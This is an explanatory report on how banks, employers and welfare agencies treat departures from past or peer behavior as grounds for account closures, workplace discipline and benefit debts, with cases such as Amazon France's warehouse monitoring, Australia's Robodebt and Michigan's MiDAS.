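These cases come largely from people who felt wronged, so they cannot show how often banks close accounts by mistake. According to *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts*, the banks do not track this. A spokesperson for JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said that "the vast majority of closures are correct, consistent with the regulatory obligations". By that measure, a closure is correct if the bank followed its obligations, even if the customer did nothing wrong.

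British banks ended 45,091 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, a tenfold rise, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). These totals include every case in which financial crime was the main reason, even those with solid evidence of fraud, so the number that began with an unusual pattern is unknown. US closures have other causes too. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 consumers had recently lost accounts, which experts attributed to banks' response to immigration policy. A US regulator found that nine large banks had dropped customers over political or religious views, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*.

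### Answering a suspicion that the bank keeps secret

A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, or disclose anything that would reveal one, because doing so could alert a real launderer to an investigation. The ban also leaves an innocent customer guessing at what to explain.

Oore Ladipo, a data analyst who lost several Chase accounts in 2018, believed that monthly wires from family in Nigeria were the cause. Chase told the New York Times that the cause was a suspected fraudster somewhere in Ladipo's network of transactions, and that it was not accusing Ladipo of anything. If an appeal had been possible, Ladipo would have defended the family wires instead of the transactions that concerned Chase.

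Confidentiality rules explain less of banks' silence than customers might think. The regulation protects a suspicious activity report and its existence, but not the underlying facts and transactions. Five US agencies explained this on September 2, 2026, in FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment, discuss its date and amount, and give suspected fraud as the reason for closing an account. The bank still complies with the regulation even though the customer may well deduce that a report exists. The statement permits these conversations but does not require them. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make the explanation mandatory.

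An explanation does not always work, even when the customer knows what to explain. Rosanna Bynoe told Chase when opening an account that it was for a susu, a community savings pool whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving a lump sum. After the bank cut off access in 2019, Bynoe's husband showed a branch banker that the couple had received the lump sum each year for three years, but the account stayed closed. The manager Ferker went to see replied, "Ask the computer that flagged you." Branch staff often have no power over such decisions.

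Sometimes the bank's own file does not clearly explain its decision. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a review of how British firms refuse, suspend and close accounts, found that firms' reasons included "non-specific financial crime concerns", such as a general worry about certain groups of customers. Some files were very brief or unclear about the reason. After checking cases by hand, several firms had to correct the reasons they had recorded. Many had put large numbers of cases under "other", a reason that a customer cannot rebut and a manager reviewing the decision can hardly test.

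New British regulations require firms ending a contract to give longer notice, sufficiently detailed and specific reasons, and information about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. According to CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688*, exceptions apply, and the rules cover only contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. Customers with older contracts may therefore have less protection than new customers.

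US banks that register with FinCEN may also share transaction records and behavioral red flags with each other, though not the reports themselves, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. One such flag is a large transfer soon after the customer adds a new payee. Citi and Bank of America were happy to keep Bynoe as a customer after Chase had refused. A bank might be more reluctant if it received a red flag about equal weekly transfers without being told about the susu.

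### Does the case for reporting also justify closure?

Banks have strong reasons to report unusual transactions. A launderer's purpose is hidden and each transfer may look lawful, so an unexpected pattern is often all that a bank can see. Trew, a lawyer at the American Bankers Association, concedes that some official red flags are vague and "may also sweep in innocent activity", but points out that bankers lack the tools and information that investigators have. An investigator can combine one bank's report with another's, or with tax and police records. A report does little harm to an innocent customer as long as it only prompts someone to look.

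Trew also cites evidence that the reports are useful. Over several years, more than 83% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority recommended for prosecution had a main subject with a related filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the reporting rules. These filings include routine forms for cash transactions above $10,000 as well as suspicious activity reports. The figure is good evidence that filings are common in serious cases, but it doesn't measure how many of the people named in filings had done wrong. Banks filed more than 1.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, and the government prosecutes only a small fraction of the people named in them. Some of the others are surely guilty, since investigators cannot pursue every case.

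Banks have a legal incentive to report, because failing to file may violate the law, while filing is protected from liability to the customer. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a law-firm memo from the mid-2000s, records complaints by banks and regulators that prosecutors had "criminalized" compliance with the rule. A sensible bank therefore files when in doubt, so its reports will include many doubtful cases. Investigators can sort through these, but if a bank closes accounts based on the number of reports, customers can lose their accounts because of doubtful cases.

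Neither argument justifies closing the account. When a customer's purpose is hidden, the bank has a reason to let someone with more information investigate, but it learns nothing new about what the customer was doing by filing a report. The penalty for failing to report does not apply to a bank that reports and keeps the account open. Closure may even hinder the investigation by warning a real launderer, who can then open an account at another bank that has no record of their habits.

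Banks have other reasons to close accounts. Watching a high-risk customer costs money, and a bank that believes it is moving stolen funds should not have to continue. If criminals are using an account to collect money from fraud victims, more people may lose money while it stays open. Trew says that no bank closes an account without human review, that staff typically ask questions first, and that reporting obligations are not the basis for closure. The New York Times also found that employees review the alerts. But a reviewer needs a reason beyond the pattern to close an account, such as false documents or a refusal to answer a specific question. Ferker and Bynoe had answered, and nothing in their published cases shows that the banks found their answers false.

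Suspending an account is easier to reverse than closing it, and a short hold on a suspicious transfer gives the bank time to ask about it. But a long suspension can do as much harm as a closure. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego who is suing Bank of America over an account with about $50,000 in it. Horn says the money has been frozen for 18 months and that losing access to it almost ruined the business.

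## What happens at work when past behavior becomes the standard?

In a warehouse, the handheld scanner that directs a worker's tasks also records them, so an employer can track the worker's habits every few seconds, compared with a few times a week for a bank tracking a customer's. Employers have always expected a certain amount of work for a wage, but a manager or an engineer used to decide how much. A company that keeps a log can instead set that amount from records of past work.

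### How logged work turns into a standard

A company can set an output rate, such as items picked per hour, as a fixed number. It can also base the rate on co-workers' recorded rates (a peer baseline) or on the worker's own earlier rate, so that any large fall counts against them.

A peer baseline can rise even if nobody works faster. Suppose ten warehouse pickers have hourly rates from 82 to 118 items, in steps of four, and the company sets the minimum at the second-lowest rate, 86. The slowest picker misses it and leaves. The second-lowest rate among the remaining nine is now 90, so the picker who met the minimum last month at 86 items an hour misses it this month at the same rate.

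Idle-time measures count the minutes in which a scanner, keyboard or mouse records nothing, often against a fixed limit that applies to everyone. They treat any gap in the recorded activity as time not worked. A picker who puts the scanner down to help a colleague lift a box is therefore counted as idle, and an office worker who reads a book at lunch is counted as working if they tap a key now and then. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* (2026) mentions tapping keys as one way people get around monitoring.

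Alerts on "unusual" activity come mainly from security tools such as the insider-risk software described earlier, which starts from the worker's own past behavior and adds other signals. Software for discipline often needs no baseline. According to *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from a workers' rights group, such software lets employers flag infractions that human managers would probably have missed and automatically add up minor ones for discipline. If the rule limits breaks to 15 minutes but everyone usually takes 16, and supervisors have ignored the extra minute for years, the software still enforces the rule, while a baseline built from those past breaks would have been more lenient.

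In 2026, most of the monitoring that Scientific American describes checks fixed expectations or has no clear standard. Burger King announced Patty, a headset chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. AI-based systems monitor delivery drivers, and many Amazon warehouses track staff through scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University who reviewed the research in 2025, says that many companies collect data only because they have the technology, leaving them with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere". Employers could later use those records to build behavioral baselines.

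### The Amazon France Logistique case

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected its offices and two of its warehouses in November 2019 and fined it €32 million on December 27, 2023. The two warehouses had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the decision, *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

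Each Amazon worker carried a scanner to document tasks such as shelving, picking and packing. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator's summary of its decision, lists three indicators that it considered illegal. "Stow Machine Gun" signaled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more. "Latency under ten minutes" covered interruptions of one to ten minutes, which Amazon recorded at the start and end of shifts and breaks. All three compare the worker with a fixed threshold, so the best-known parts of the case involve no behavioral baseline.

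The system also compared workers with their own past performance. Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon sent workers an "awareness letter", to discuss whether they needed retraining, if they had too much idle time or their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed these letters. A worker's previous week was therefore an enforcement target, although the first consequence was mild.

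Under a rule like this, a good week can get someone into trouble. A picker who usually handles 100 items an hour, reaches 110 one week and drops to 98 the next has fallen by 10.9% and meets the condition, while a colleague who handles 80 an hour every week never does. If a picker's weekly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 7%. The picker would then meet the condition in roughly 8% of weeks, or about four times a year, without any change in effort or skill. A steady slowdown of 9% a week would escape the rule, just as gradual theft can escape a rolling window, so the rule is a poor measure of whether someone is doing enough work.

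The CNIL had two legal objections to Amazon's system, both under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. An employer that processes personal data without consent generally needs another legal basis, and Amazon relied on its legitimate interest in running its warehouses. The CNIL accepted that this interest was real but ruled that it did not justify the three indicators, because they intruded too far on workers. It also found that Amazon kept too much data. Supervisors could see every detail of each worker's indicators for 31 days, although real-time data and weekly statistics would have been enough to help, reassign, train and assess workers.

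The regulator particularly objected that the idle-time indicators could require employees "to justify every break or interruption". Amazon had told the regulator that idle time was usually caused by a technical fault, an employee who had not mastered the task, or excessive unauthorized breaks. In the first two cases the worker has broken no rule, but the scanner cannot distinguish the three, so a supervisor has to ask the worker to explain.

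Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect. It said the speed indicator gave workers enough time to inspect items and adopt safe postures, and the idle-time indicator revealed problems in the supply chain that could endanger people. It still promised to drop the speed indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30.

Amazon also appealed, and on December 23, 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, partly agreed. According to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), ACA-Europe's digest of European administrative rulings, the court held that the indicators were lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions. It upheld the finding that Amazon had kept the data too long, but reduced the fine to €15 million.

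PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The speed indicator did not push anyone to work faster, since it only flagged scans that were abnormally close together. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and did not govern legally guaranteed breaks. The latency indicator applied only around scheduled breaks. The court thus looked at when each indicator was triggered, while the CNIL had looked at what it is like to work under all of them. A picker who has never been idle for ten minutes may still hurry back from the toilet because of the limit, but the court did not treat that pressure as excessive.

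The finding on data retention would do little to prevent a rule that compares each week with the last, because such a rule needs only two weekly totals. The CNIL itself recommended weekly totals as less intrusive. They reveal less about a person's day, but an employer can still require someone to match an earlier total.

### What quota laws require employers to disclose

California and New York require large warehouse employers to disclose each quota in writing, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any penalty for falling short. California's AB 701 has been in force since January 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act since June 2023. Both laws apply to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Neither allows a quota that prevents workers from taking their meal and rest breaks or using the bathroom.

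In California, workers who believe that a quota has caused them to miss a break or made the work unsafe can also request the last 90 days of their own speed records. New York lets workers request their own records and six months of combined figures for similar employees at the same site. New York's rule is much more useful when the baseline is coworkers' speed, because workers can't check that comparison from their own speed alone.

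Amazon and California's Labor Commissioner have disputed whether a peer baseline counts as a quota. In June 2024, the commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon argued that it had no fixed quotas and evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of peer-to-peer system, and Amazon appealed. If Amazon's argument succeeded, an employer could avoid disclosing a target by basing it on co-workers' output.

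A standard based on a worker's own past output fits awkwardly with laws on work quotas. Under the French 10% rule, someone who picked 4,000 items last week would have to pick at least 3,600 this week, and the minimum would change every week. New York requires an updated description within two business days of any change to a quota, so an employer there might have to send each worker a new notice every week. The employer could try to avoid this by arguing that a letter about retraining is not a penalty.

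### Why workers hold back

Workers who know that today's output will determine tomorrow's target have a reason to produce less today. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled it with planned economies in mind, where a factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher one next year. The arithmetic is the same for a single worker. The worker earns a bonus b for each unit above the target (and loses b for each unit below it), and the next target moves by a fraction λ of the gap between output and the current target:

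next target = current target + λ × (output − current target)

Suppose b is $1 and λ is 0.5, and the worker produces ten more units than usual in one period only. They earn an extra $10. The next target is five units higher, so a return to the usual output pays $5 less. The target then moves halfway back each time, and the following losses are $2.50, $1.25 and so on. Altogether the worker loses $10, exactly what they gained. The only benefit is that the gain comes first, and money now is worth somewhat more than money later. With a discount rate of r per period, an extra unit is worth:

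b × r / (r + λ)

If r is 0.05, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9% of the stated bonus. The company promised $10 for the ten extra units, but the worker ends up about 91 cents better off, so anyone who finds the extra work tiring has good reason not to do it.

Updating the target more often makes the problem worse. A discount rate of 5% suits a target that moves once a year. For a target that moves every week, the equivalent rate is about 0.1%, and the worker keeps only about 0.2% of the bonus for an extra unit. A target that rises but never falls is worse still, because one extra unit would earn the worker a $1 bonus but cost 50 cents in every later period, a present cost of $10 at the annual rate.

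Workers who expect to leave soon have less to lose from a higher future target. If a worker has a 10% chance of leaving after each period, the value of an extra unit at the annual rate rises from 9% to 25% of the bonus. Amazon's French warehouses used 21,000 temporary workers in 2019, alongside 6,200 employees, and many of the temporary workers would have left before a higher target could affect them.

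A peer baseline gives each worker less reason to limit their output, but the group has as much reason as before. If the target follows the average of 50 workers, one person's extra unit raises that average by a fiftieth of a unit, so the worker keeps about 98% of the bonus for it. But if all 50 speed up, they all face the higher target. Each worker would therefore like the others to hold back, and a group that can enforce this will do better than one that cannot.

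The sociologist Donald Roy worked in such a group for eleven months in 1944 and 1945, as a drill operator in an American machine shop, and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece and guaranteed a minimum hourly wage. On jobs with generous rates, the operators could have earned considerably more, but they stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they expected that higher earnings would lead management to time the job again and cut the price per piece. Experienced operators taught newcomers the limit, and people who reached it early spent the rest of the shift doing very little.

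Roy also saw operators slow down on badly paid jobs, where they had no hope of earning much above the guaranteed wage, so fear of a higher standard does not explain all the slack in the shop. Before raising a standard, management also had to notice high earnings and decide to act on them, an uncertainty that software removes when it recalculates a target every week.

In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval isolated the mechanism in a laboratory experiment where participants played firms and workers over several periods. A firm could use a worker's early output to demand more later, and many workers who could have produced more held back to hide it. The effect nearly disappeared when firms competed for workers or workers competed for firms. The experiment is good evidence that people reason this way, but it doesn't measure how much output real companies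 lose. It also suggests that the effect should be strongest where employers and employees have few alternatives to each other.

The weekly rule at Amazon's French warehouses was like a ratchet with λ equal to 1, because each week's standard depended entirely on the previous week's output. Weitzman's formula does not apply directly, since pickers risked a letter rather than a lost bonus. But a picker who wanted to avoid letters still had a reason never to have an exceptional week.

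### When enforcement changes the record

A worker who holds back also changes the data the employer will use to compute the next baseline. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a paper in machine-learning theory, calls a prediction performative if using it changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. A forecast of someone's output, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome if the person knows they will be questioned for missing it.

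Suppose software flags the longest 5% of breaks, which at first means breaks of more than 12 minutes. Workers who dislike being questioned start coming back after 11. When the company updates the software with the new records, the longest 5% begin at 11 minutes, so workers come back after 10. By the summer, the software is flagging breaks that everyone considered normal in the spring, although the company never decided to shorten breaks.

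A baseline built from a worker's own past can tighten even if the average hardly moves. Suppose a picker's daily rate averages 100 items an hour, with a standard deviation of 6. A day at 90 has a z-score of about −1.7, well within a threshold of 3. The picker learns that bad days bring questions and, to look consistent, settles into a steady 95, with a standard deviation of 1. After the next update, a day at 90 has a z-score of −5 and is flagged because the picker's usual variation has shrunk.

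Retraining can eventually stop tightening a standard. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the behavior that results from its own use. They prove that repeated retraining settles on such a model if behavior responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

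A company can misinterpret even a stable model. Its predictions for the steady picker would be very accurate because the picker has learned to match them, but a manager might think they show the picker's natural pace. To find out how the picker would otherwise work, the company would have to stop enforcing the baseline for a while, or compare the picker with similar people who had never been subject to it.

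### What monitoring does on average

Most research on workplace monitoring compares monitored workers with unmonitored ones, or more monitoring with less. The studies discussed here did not test what happens when an employer holds workers to their own past behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about that practice.

Reviews of this research find small average effects. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), a meta-analysis, combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. The table shows the correlations between electronic monitoring and four outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

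| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as working slowly on purpose | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The harm per person is small, though an employer with 100,000 staff might still care about it. The zero correlation with performance weakens the case for monitoring more, because employers most often justify monitoring as a way to maintain or improve performance. Siegel and colleagues also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects on satisfaction and stress, and that laboratory studies underestimate what happens in real workplaces.

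*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of another meta-analysis, similarly found that organizations get better results if they monitor more transparently and less invasively. By 2022 the analysis covered more than 23,000 people and showed no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American. All types of monitoring tended to increase stress. People who understood how their employer monitored them and would use the data reported more fairness and job satisfaction than people who did not.

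Equitable Growth (2024), a US think tank, found that monitoring intended to support workers, for example by protecting their safety, did not appear to be related to worse health and well-being. Monitoring used to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up was much more strongly related to both. Unhappy workplaces may also discipline people more, so the discipline may not have caused the harm. Still, the findings suggest that using a baseline to offer training would do less damage than using it to issue warnings.

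### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Two studies in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) found that monitoring increased rule-breaking. The first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those who were monitored were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing office equipment and working slowly on purpose. This could simply mean that employers monitor workplaces where people already break rules.

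The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave them all an opportunity to cheat. Those who believed they were being monitored cheated more. They were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior, and Thiel and colleagues think this is why they cheated more. Monitored participants cheated less when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

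A one-session experiment cannot show how people behave after a year of monitoring, when they could lose their jobs for cheating. The correlation of 0.09 in the meta-analysis is in the same direction but weak. If the explanation is right, it applies fairly strongly to baselines set from an employee's own past behavior. An employee who must match last week's figures may stop asking whether the work is any good, because that judgment is now left to the software.

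Close observation can also make people hide useful behavior. In *Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein found that factory workers in China who were being observed concealed what they did through codes and other costly means. In a field experiment, even a modest increase in privacy for a group of workers led to a lasting improvement in their production line's performance. The workers used the privacy partly to try better methods that departed from the approved ones. A baseline would count those methods as deviations, so enforcing it could prevent improvements the employer wants.

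### Where monitoring has helped

The best evidence in favor of monitoring comes from cases with a specific wrong to detect. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examined 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by servers. The software looked for patterns in the sales records that were hard to explain innocently, not for changes in a server's habits. Measured theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. In dollars, revenue rose by much more than theft fell, probably because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

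Monitoring for a specific breach can have side effects too. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronic monitoring made truck drivers less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, possibly because they hurried to finish within the recorded hours. The same article reports that an Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brain waves. The headbands measured fatigue itself rather than compliance with a rule meant to reduce it, such as the limit on driving hours.

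Monitoring can also improve work that the employer does not pay for directly. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, ran a field experiment in Kenya with remote workers whose task had several parts. Workers did better on the unpaid parts when they could see more of what the people checking their work were doing, although the pay and the technology stayed the same, apparently because they cared that someone was looking.

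Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, came closest to testing a baseline. They hired data-entry workers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, for a trial of 434 people, according to UC San Diego. Everyone first worked for two hours while software sent screenshots and activity summaries every ten minutes. The researchers then divided the workers at the median number of accurate entries, according to the trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry. They randomly varied whether surveillance continued for the remaining six hours and whether workers were told that this decision was based on their performance. Dividing workers at the median meant that each person's first two hours were compared with other workers' results, so the standard came from peers.

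In Kala and Lyons's study, surveillance had no significant effect on output on average. But top performers' productivity dropped by nearly 20% when they could work without the software and heard no explanation, Scientific American reports. It did not drop when they heard that they had earned the freedom through good work. Some of the workers who got no explanation may have concluded that nobody cared about the job any more. Kala and Lyons used past output to decide whom to trust and never to set a higher target, so these workers had no reason to fear that good work would raise their targets. An employer that told the same people to match their first two hours for the rest of the day might have got a very different result.

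## How do benefit agencies turn an irregular pattern into a debt or a fraud case?

Few welfare agencies judge a claimant or shop only against its own past behavior. Their tools mix several methods, such as checking a claim against tax records, comparing a shop with its neighbors, or scoring a claim by its resemblance to past frauds. The law usually sets who qualifies for a benefit and how much they get, but an agency often cannot see whether a claimant meets those rules. It therefore looks for irregular patterns, and some agencies have treated such patterns as proof that the rules were not met.

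| System | What it compares | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt (Australia) | Income reported each fortnight with a longer total spread evenly | The person's own tax record, recast as a steady income |
| MiDAS (Michigan) | Reported earnings with employers' quarterly figures | Mostly record matching, with some averaging |
| Checks on food-benefit retailers (US) | A store's transactions with those of similar stores | Peer baseline, plus fixed patterns |
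| Fraud models (Denmark) | Households and foreign ties with patterns the agency considers risky | Mainly other people's patterns |
| Universal Credit advances model (UK) | A new request with earlier fraudulent ones | Past cases |
| Universal Credit reviews (UK) | A claim with a list of risky circumstances | Fixed rules, plus random selection |

### Robodebt and the steady earner

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with what their employers had told the tax office. Unemployment benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If the reported income did not match the tax data and the person supplied no better information,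 the scheme divided the tax total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the next 13. The tax record shows only a total of A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights. The person claimed benefits only in the second half of the year, and truthfully reported no income. Take a simplified benefit that pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. The person was entitled to the full A$600, but the averaged income gives:

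600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175

The scheme would find an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing. By the same arithmetic, they could have received A$175 in each fortnight when they were working, but they made no claim then, so nothing offsets the debt.

Averaging income across fortnights gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for only part of a year seldom do. Robodebt compared them with a hypothetical steady earner rather than with their own past habits, so a person whose income was irregular but lawful would not match its standard.

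The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Compliance staff could previously get pay records from employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from a job they had left years before. If they did not reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the agency could use the averaged figure to raise a debt, and it often added a 10% penalty.

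In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. In 2020 the government announced refunds for about 470,000 debts. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

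The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. By the Commission's figures, the scheme cost about A$971 million to run and unwind, and saved about A$406 million.

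### From a discrepancy to a finding of fraud

Robodebt mostly produced debts, but MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency began using in October 2013, also produced findings of fraud, which require intent. As claimants described it in the lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the system sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount.

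Michigan's system wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake that takes its figures from Proof News. The state later reviewed 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The 93% is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the share of all honest claimants whom the system accused. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. But a mismatch between two sets of records cannot show whether someone lied, and an unanswered questionnaire adds little evidence if the person may never have seen it. With only 7% of the reviewed accusations correct, the flags might have been acceptable as a reason to phone people, but they were far too inaccurate to justify fines.

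Averaging can help claimants. In Britain, Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after someone with a disability, and they lose all of it in any week when they earn more than a fixed limit, which was about £196 in late 2025. A carer who earns £250 one week and £100 the next would lose the first week's allowance if officials looked at each week alone, but would qualify for both weeks if they used the average of £175. The law lets officials average irregular earnings when that gives a more accurate picture. The guidance that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave its staff from 2015 left this discretion out. Its top official, Peter Schofield, admitted the mistake in a parliamentary hearing, published as the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). He estimated that it affected about 26,000 people. Finding them could mean going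 through 200,000 cases over two years.

In Australia, people with uneven earnings ended up with debts that people with even earnings would not have had, because the government averaged their incomes instead of using the fortnightly figures the law required. The same happened in Britain, where the government did not average incomes even though the law allowed it.

### Stores that do not sell like their neighbors

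The US food-benefit program, SNAP, gives people a card with money they can spend on food at authorized stores. Some store owners "traffic" in benefits, for example by charging a card $100 for no food and giving the customer $50 in cash. Both sides gain and neither has a reason to report it, so the Department of Agriculture looks for signs of trafficking in the card records.

Some signs are fixed patterns, such as several purchases from one household within a short time, or many totals ending in the same number of cents. The department also uses a peer baseline, comparing the store's transactions with those of similar stores nearby. Suppose a small grocery sells bulk packs of meat for $80, while other small groceries in the area sell mostly milk and snacks, with an average sale of $9. The meat seller's transactions will look highly abnormal unless the department knows what the store sells.

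Section 278.6 of title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the department disqualify a store that has broken the program's rules. The evidence may include reports of card transactions and "inconsistent redemption data", so an investigator need not have witnessed an illegal exchange. The department first sends the owner a letter listing the charges, and the owner has ten days to respond. The usual penalty for trafficking is permanent disqualification, which takes effect when the owner receives the notice of disqualification. The department may impose a fine instead if the owner has strong evidence that the store had an effective program to prevent violations.

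An owner can then ask a federal court to consider the case afresh, but must carry the burden of proof. In *Irobe v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the owner had to show that the store had probably not broken the rules. It found the owner's explanations too weak to justify a trial and upheld a permanent disqualification that relied on transaction data.

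In SNAP, unlike at a warehouse that requires workers to match last week's output, deviating from the baseline is not itself a violation. No rule forbids a store from having larger sales than its neighbors, and an owner who proves that it sold real food has a complete defense. In practice, this defense requires itemized receipts and supplier invoices for the suspicious period. A shop with a basic till may not have these records, and without them it could not safely exceed its neighbors' sales.

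Investigators cannot make undercover visits to a quarter of a million stores often enough to catch each illegal exchange, so they have good reason to use transaction data to choose which stores to investigate. That is a much weaker reason to ban a store permanently without a visit, especially when visiting the meat seller would take an afternoon.

### Denmark's models of unusual lives

Denmark pays some benefits at a higher rate to people who live alone, and restricts others for people who live abroad. In *Coded Injustice*, Amnesty International (2024) reported that Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays many of the country's benefits, used up to 60 algorithmic models to flag people for investigation. One, called "Really Single", estimates whether a claimant has an undeclared partner, partly from living arrangements that the agency considers atypical. Another, "Model Abroad", detects ties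 to countries outside the European Economic Area.

These models mainly compare claimants with patterns in other people's lives. A claimant's three-generation household may look unusual in Denmark even if they have always lived that way. Amnesty argued that the models put migrants, people with disabilities and people in unconventional households at greater risk of investigation, and that the system might amount to social scoring, which European law bans. The agency rejected the comparison with social scoring and said that using citizenship as a factor did not count as processing sensitive personal data.

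Amnesty received redacted documents about some of the models, but not full access to the code and data. Its investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agency looks for, but Amnesty could not determine how often the models were wrong or whether they found more fraud than random checks would have.

British officials have held up Denmark as an example of what is possible. They told the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, that Denmark had around 100 machine-learning models to help tackle fraud and that its government had spent three to four years making its data accurate and compatible (*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). Better data would reduce mistakes about where someone lives, but it would not settle whether two people who share an address are a couple.

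Britain has the same difficulty. A couple receives less than two single people, and DWP has been developing a model to find claimants who live with an undeclared partner. Neil Couling, who leads its work on fraud, told the Public Accounts Committee that no data can prove that two people live together as a couple. He recalled that, decades ago, officials visiting claimants would ask whether they shared a salt and pepper pot. If officials cannot say exactly what makes two people a couple, a statistical pattern can easily become the real test, and claimants will struggle to prove that the model wrongly flagged them.

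### How Britain chooses claims to check

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. DWP began Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find claims it was paying incorrectly, and had completed about 1.15 million by March 2025. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may be paying too much or too little, or may involve fraud, so being chosen for a review is not an accusation.

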